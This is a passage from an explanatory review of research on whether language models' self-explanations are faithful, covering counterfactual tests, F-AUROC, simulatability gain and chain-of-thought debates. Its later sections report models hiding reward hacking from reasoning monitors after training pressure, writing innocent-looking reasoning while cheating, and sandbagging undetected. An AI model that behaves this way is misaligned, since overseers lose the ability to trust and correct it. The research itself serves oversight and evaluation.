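| 13B, explains after | 39.4% | 28.6% | 82.0% | 0.227 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 13B, explains before | 45.5% | 30.2% | 78.4% | 0.189 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
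| 70B, explains after | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| 70B, explains before | 37.2% | 28.8% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

The two tests' results differ most on ECQA. Its explanations look the most faithful of any dataset's on the CT, with only 24.1% unfaithfulness for the largest model, but they score 0.083 on the CCT, compared with 0.411 for e-SNLI. ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. This is a mild, unintended form of the copying strategy.

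Models of every size scored higher on e-SNLI when they explained after answering, but higher on ComVE when they explained first. The largest model did best on both datasets. However, the models were imitating human examples, and Siegel and colleagues warn that the choice of examples can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model.

### What the second paper revised

The 2025 study is much larger, covering 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 34 are pretrained models like those in the first study, and 41 are models that developers had also trained to follow instructions. The researchers tested each model on 20,000 insertions per dataset. They had found that many insertions that passed the old filter still read very unnaturally, so they kept only the best 5%.

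They also tried a simpler measure, the phi-CCT, which replaces the distance with a 1 if the top answer changed and a 0 if it did not. It treats influence as all-or-nothing, which the first paper had criticised, but it still explained 92% of the variance in CCT scores across models, datasets and prompts, while the original CT explained only 9%. Insertions that cause a large shift without changing the top answer were fairly rare.

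This weakens the claim in the first paper's title. The probabilities can still help a researcher interpret a single case, but they hardly affect the overall scores. The CCT was better than the CT mostly because it included a comparison with words that had no influence. The authors accept this and recommend the phi-CCT as a replacement. It can also be used on more models, since companies do not always reveal their models' answer probabilities.

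A more serious problem affects both correlations. Call the share of influential words that explanations mention the true positive rate, $T$, and the share of uninfluential words that they mention the false positive rate, $F$. If there are $k$ influential words for every uninfluential one, then

$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(Tk+F)\,\big((1-T)k+(1-F)\big)}}.$$

A talkative model that mentions 80% of influential words and 30% of the others would have a phi-CCT of about 0.50 if the two kinds of word were equally common. With one influential word per hundred uninfluential ones, its score would fall to about 0.11, even though it still mentions each kind at the same rate. A terse model that mentions 30% of influential words and 1% of the others would fall only from 0.40 to 0.25 under the same change, so it would then rank above the talkative model.

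Real insertions are closer to the unequal case. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer, and the model scored as more faithful on both correlations when the prompt asked it to be concise. The difference in scores reflects how rare influential words were in the test, as well as how informative the explanations were.

F-AUROC avoids this by using only $T$ and $F$, which do not depend on how common influential words are. The researchers ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one setting that leaves length open. They plot $T$ against $F$ for each level and add the points for mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1). The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, which ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones. The talkative model would score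 0.75 and the terse one 0.645. A single model that could write both kinds of explanation on request would score about 0.79, so a model can raise its score by being informative at different lengths.

### What the theorems rule out

The first paper said that the CCT "cannot be trivially gamed", and the second defines gameability precisely. A metric is $\alpha$-gameable if some model, given unlimited data, can score at least $\alpha$ on it even though the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words' influence on its answers. A reader of those explanations would learn nothing about whether a word mattered from seeing it mentioned.

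The CT, scored so that 1 is perfect, is 1-gameable on every dataset. The proof uses a model that picks answers at random and repeats the whole question as its explanation. Its explanations never omit an influential word, so it scores 1. The CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable, because the correlation between independent quantities tends to 0 as the dataset grows. F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. If mentions are independent of influence, $T$ and $F$ converge to the same value, so every point falls on the diagonal and the area is 0.5, the lowest possible score.

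These results rule out only strategies that ignore which words influenced the answer. A model could still score well by listing the influential adjectives and adverbs without explaining anything. It could also be faithful in general but hide reasons its raters would dislike. Siegel and colleagues raise both possibilities and are especially concerned about developers who train models on such a metric alongside other goals.

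Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models by rewarding explanations that mentioned an insertion if it had changed the answer and omitted it if it had not. When the insertions were random words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3. These scores are not comparable with those from the earlier papers because the test data contained equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions.

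The models did not learn to copy the prompt, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. The skill also transferred poorly from random words to hints such as a teacher's opinion. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions were influential, and they never updated the record, so the models may have improved partly by changing their answers to fit it.

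### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

In the 75-model study, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC within each family. Every metric rose with accuracy on the tasks, and F-AUROC was the most closely associated with it. Instruction training had less effect than it appears from the raw scores. It let users control the length of explanations, but at a given size the trained and untrained models differed mostly in how much they mentioned rather than in how well they separated influential words from the rest.

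Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a similar trend with a different test. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Success correlated strongly with model size ($\rho = 0.87$), rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The test measures whether a model can predict its own behaviour, which is not quite the same as whether its explanations give the reasons for its answers, but the similar result makes the size trend more credible.

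The trend may still be weak evidence about the cases that matter most for oversight. On common-sense questions, a capable model probably reasons much as people expect, so if it has learned to write explanations that people find plausible, they will often be accurate even without any introspection. Siegel and colleagues make this point and suggest testing models that have an incentive to hide how they decide, for example where the only way to get full marks is to use information they have been told to ignore.

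### Self-consistency and word matching

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like the CT measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but the model might produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes that happen to agree. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models, and the results varied widely between tests. For one Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. They found no clear effect of model size, though they used only 100 examples per task.

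Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention reveals something about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word changes the output, the reasoning depends on that word in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that examining a model's internals isn't guaranteed to reveal its reasoning either. One well-known method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activity often picked up unrelated features instead. They think a robust assessment may need both kinds of test.

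The reply is stronger when an explanation fails the test than when it passes. The "greyish" explanation omitted a word that demonstrably changed the answer, whatever happened inside the network. An explanation that mentions the word may still misdescribe how it affected the answer. *NeuroFaith* (2025) tries to address this problem by comparing explanations with an analysis of the model's internals.

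*From Plausible to Actionable* objects that a single run is weak evidence because a model's output can vary between runs. Siegel's experiments remove this variation by always taking the most probable next word. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how faithful the explanations are when a model samples its words at random.

Both of Siegel's papers acknowledge that the word matching is crude. It misses synonyms, and it counts a word as mentioned even when the explanation calls it irrelevant. Inserting one word at a time also misses redundant reasons. If the text already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one changes little, even if the model uses it. The researchers tried having a language model judge the mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce new errors.

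### Independent comparisons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether metrics can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, and random guessing would do so half the time.

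The CT scored 0.000 on all four tasks with both models. Ties probably account for some of this, because the scoring counts a tie as a failure and a pass-or-fail test will often give both explanations the same mark. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass-or-fail versions of four other metrics with graded ones, the scores rose sharply, in one case from 0.008 to 0.824. Even so, none of the seven metrics they tested consistently beat guessing.

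They did not test the CCT, which gives one score for a whole set of explanations and so cannot rank a single pair. However, they call its graded measure of influence a promising direction. This is consistent with the finding that probabilities barely matter, because grading helps to separate two individual explanations but adds little to an average over thousands.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests the CCT more directly, on images, by removing an object from a picture instead of adding a word to a text. Its acknowledgements list a grant to Camburu, so it is not fully independent of Siegel's group. Across eight models and two datasets, the image version of the CT gave scores between 0.858 and 0.960, which hardly distinguished the models. This is partly because, unlike the original CT, it counts every unchanged answer as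 a pass.

In the image version of the CCT, explanations written after the answer scored higher than those written before it in all 16 comparisons, averaging 0.303 against 0.200 on one dataset and 0.264 against 0.129 on the other. The Llama 2 results on ComVE showed the opposite, so the advantage may depend on the task.

Mayne and colleagues have a different concern, that random insertions produce unnatural inputs and that the older metrics lose their signal on the most advanced models. The ComVE result shows how little signal there can be, since only about 280 of 20,000 insertions (1.4%) changed the answer.

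## Testing whether explanations help predict what a model will do

Many tests of faithfulness only work when the model makes a mistake. One common kind puts a hint in the question, such as a remark that the answer is C, and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. Another looks for errors in the written reasoning that the model silently corrects or skips. Better models follow fewer misleading hints and make fewer errors, so these tests have less to measure. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

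Some signal remains. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints into questions in more than 9,000 test cases and still found systematic underreporting. But developers can hardly rely on a test that works only if hints can sway the model. Mayne and colleagues start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. A test of this should keep working as models improve, because even a perfect model has to change its answer when the relevant facts change.

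### How the test works

A model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second patient who differs slightly from the first. Another model, the observer, sees both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts how the original model will judge the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The original model then judges the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions against its answer.

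Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the observer's accuracy in the two conditions:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 errors in every hundred predictions, so NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate. NSG subtracts the accuracy without explanations because an observer can often guess the second answer from the first. A 2024 version of the test measured only accuracy with the explanation, so it also credited explanations for those guesses.

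The result also depends heavily on the choice of second question. If it is too different from the first, the observer has to guess what else the model has learned. In an example from the earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be faithful, but it doesn't show what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

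*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and co-workers, tests meaningful concepts instead of random words. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age, and the test changes each in turn. Changing one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how two factors work together. It can also describe impossible people. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

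They therefore took both questions from existing tables of data, turning the entries into short descriptions. They grouped numbers such as age into bands and paired entries that differed in at most two features. This limit allows some interaction between features while keeping the first explanation relevant. For one model, Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as they allowed larger differences.

Five of the seven datasets contain real records, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes and a bank's marketing campaign. The sixth is synthetic and covers employees who might quit. The seventh consists of generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail, and the paired dilemmas differ in how many people of each type are involved.

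### What the explanations were worth

The researchers tested 18 models in January 2026, using 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and averaging the results over five observer models. Newer models have since overtaken these. The table shows ten of the 18, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
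|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
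| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior on average. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG, at 36.5%. NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. This qualifies the 2025 finding that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Greater size seems to make weak models' explanations more faithful up to a modest level of ability, but beyond that it predicts faithfulness poorly. Giving models more time to reason made little difference to NSG.

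These scores don't measure how good the models' judgements were. On the heart disease questions, no model was right more than about 61% of the time. A faithful explanation of a bad decision is still useful to an overseer who wants to know what the model will do next.

The benefit also depends on the observer. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised that of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger observer, only from 79.4% to 84.2%. This is mildly encouraging for scalable oversight, where the supervisor is weaker than the model it oversees. But because an NSG score depends on the observers as well as the model, scores from studies with different observers are not directly comparable.

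### Where explanations mislead

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several small models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there, which means its explanations made observers' predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%.

In one dilemma, the car could continue straight into a barrier, killing four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The women survived in both versions, but GPT-5.2's explanation of its first choice did not suggest that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 made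 the same two choices and also appealed to a principle of inaction.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if every observer predicts wrongly after reading it. Rates of such explanations ranged from about 6% to 15%. The observers might also have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these errors may have other causes. Chance may be one, since each model answered each question only once and might answer differently on another run. The researchers estimated how well an observer could do by always predicting a model's most common answer. This gave a maximum NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, both far above the measured scores of about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall, at least for these two models.

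They also checked whether models were hiding biases. For each feature, they compared how often explanations were highly misleading when it changed with how often they were when it stayed the same. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and were not covering up prejudice.

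Individual cases can look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, but reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise identical. Its explanation of the first answer discussed her occupation and the gender pay gap but not her race or marital status, so it clearly left out something important. Because the test allowed two features to change at once, though, the example cannot show which one mattered.

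### Do models know something about themselves?

A positive NSG does not prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Without explanations, observers predicted changes too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time, depending on the observer. With explanations, this fell to 12–20%. The researchers see this as explanations correcting a bias. But an explanation might have this effect just by making the first answer sound well founded, whether or not the explanation was true of the model.

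Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own decisions by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer to the same question. If a model has such knowledge, its own explanations should be more useful for predicting what it will do. The table uses the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
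|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she was new to the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and education. Both models then considered a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

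The advantage was statistically significant in every family but small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own, so observers could get most of that benefit from any capable model that had seen the question and the answer. This weakens the main result as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but not as evidence that they are useful.

Other factors could also account for the remaining few points. Most of these models write out private reasoning before they answer, and a model can draw on that text when it explains itself. The researchers reply that the Gemma 3 models, which don't do this, still had an advantage. But their advantage was the smallest, and it fell to 0.8 points when the comparison included all four Gemma models. The researchers also randomly placed the explanation before or after the answer. When it came first, even a Gemma model's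 explanation could influence its answer, much as a reasoning trace would.

A model might also explain itself better than others can without observing its own workings. If it tends to give a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job, this tendency will affect both its answers and its explanations of them. This is close to Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure self-consistency. It may not matter to an overseer who only wants good predictions, but it matters to the claim that models have "privileged access" to their own decision-making.

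### Does this contradict "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability"?

In July 2025, Siegel co-authored *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* with Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025). They argue that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call reasoning faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the reasoning includes all the relevant causes of the answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, which they think is a mistake.

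Their evidence comes from earlier experiments. When researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers at length without mentioning the pattern. In another study, when models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models can also correct a mistake without saying so, for example by calculating the long side of a triangle as 16 and then using the right value, 13, in the next step.

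Barez and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is that a language model processes many things in parallel, whereas a written explanation is a single sequence. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, so deleting a written step sometimes doesn't change the answer. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models, and that on hard problems the written steps may be part of the real computation.

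Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint-based tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out much of what happened in the network. On multi-step reasoning questions, they found that many of the chains these tests had labeled unfaithful were faithful by other metrics, including more than half of them in some models. This is a fair objection to inferring too much from one omission, but it is weaker if the omitted hint decided the answer, since that is what a reader would want to know.

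The two papers that Siegel co-wrote disagree less than their titles suggest. With an NSG of 35%, about two thirds of the observers' errors remain, which is consistent with the warning that explanations are not sufficient on their own. Mayne and colleagues accept that unfaithfulness is widespread and argue only against discarding self-explanations. The papers also focus on different kinds of text, short explanations written for users and the model's full reasoning. When the 2026 team compared these for the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations gave a higher NSG than the full reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

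They still differ in what they require of an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, it combines a rough estimate of the sum with more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Someone who believed this explanation could still predict the model's sums, so it might do well on a test of prediction while being wrong about the process. It would fail only on questions where the two methods give different answers.

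An observer can also fail to use good information. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three AI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. It graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have got by always giving the most common grade. Two people with the same information agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either of them. A low NSG could also reflect a weak observer, so it is better to use several observers.

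In their second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. A rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the result gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped. NSG's baseline is meant to catch this problem. Mayne and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Hong and Roth that found positive results with a similar prediction test on generated questions in a single domain.

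### When a model has a reason to mislead

A model has little to gain from misrepresenting how it assesses diabetes risk. Mayne and colleagues say they do not know how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model may be trying to hide its reasoning. They add that an average cannot give the worst-case guarantees that safety-critical uses may need. For example, an explanation method could remove a third of an overseer's errors overall and still fail whenever the model misbehaved.

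Training can accidentally give a model a reason to hide things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often as before.

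Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which models trained against a monitor learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating. Siegel also co-wrote a 2025 paper on whether models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities without being detected by a monitor that reads their reasoning.

In principle, NSG could expose a model that cheats without saying so, because an observer who read its innocent explanation would wrongly predict honest work on the next task. But this requires pairs of tasks in which the opportunity to cheat changes, and tables of patients and employees contain no such pairs. Mayne and colleagues suggest having a language model generate questions that target a particular concern, as they did for social stereotypes.

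They also suggest using NSG as a training reward. Ordinary training may already help, since NSG tended to rise over the later stages of training in the Olmo 3 models, reaching 34.3% in one of them. Rewarding NSG directly would be safer than penalising suspicious words, because the explanation would have to match what the model does. But a model could raise its score by making its decisions simpler and easier to predict. Cheah and colleagues' training experiment left a similar doubt, because it could not rule out that models had changed their answers to fit their explanations.

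A model that recognised the test could also explain itself well only during the test. The researchers had three judge models look for signs of this awareness in more than 145,000 explanations. At least one judge found strong signs in only six explanations, and in four of those Gemini 3 Pro had recognised the diabetes dataset. The check could only find awareness that a model put into words.
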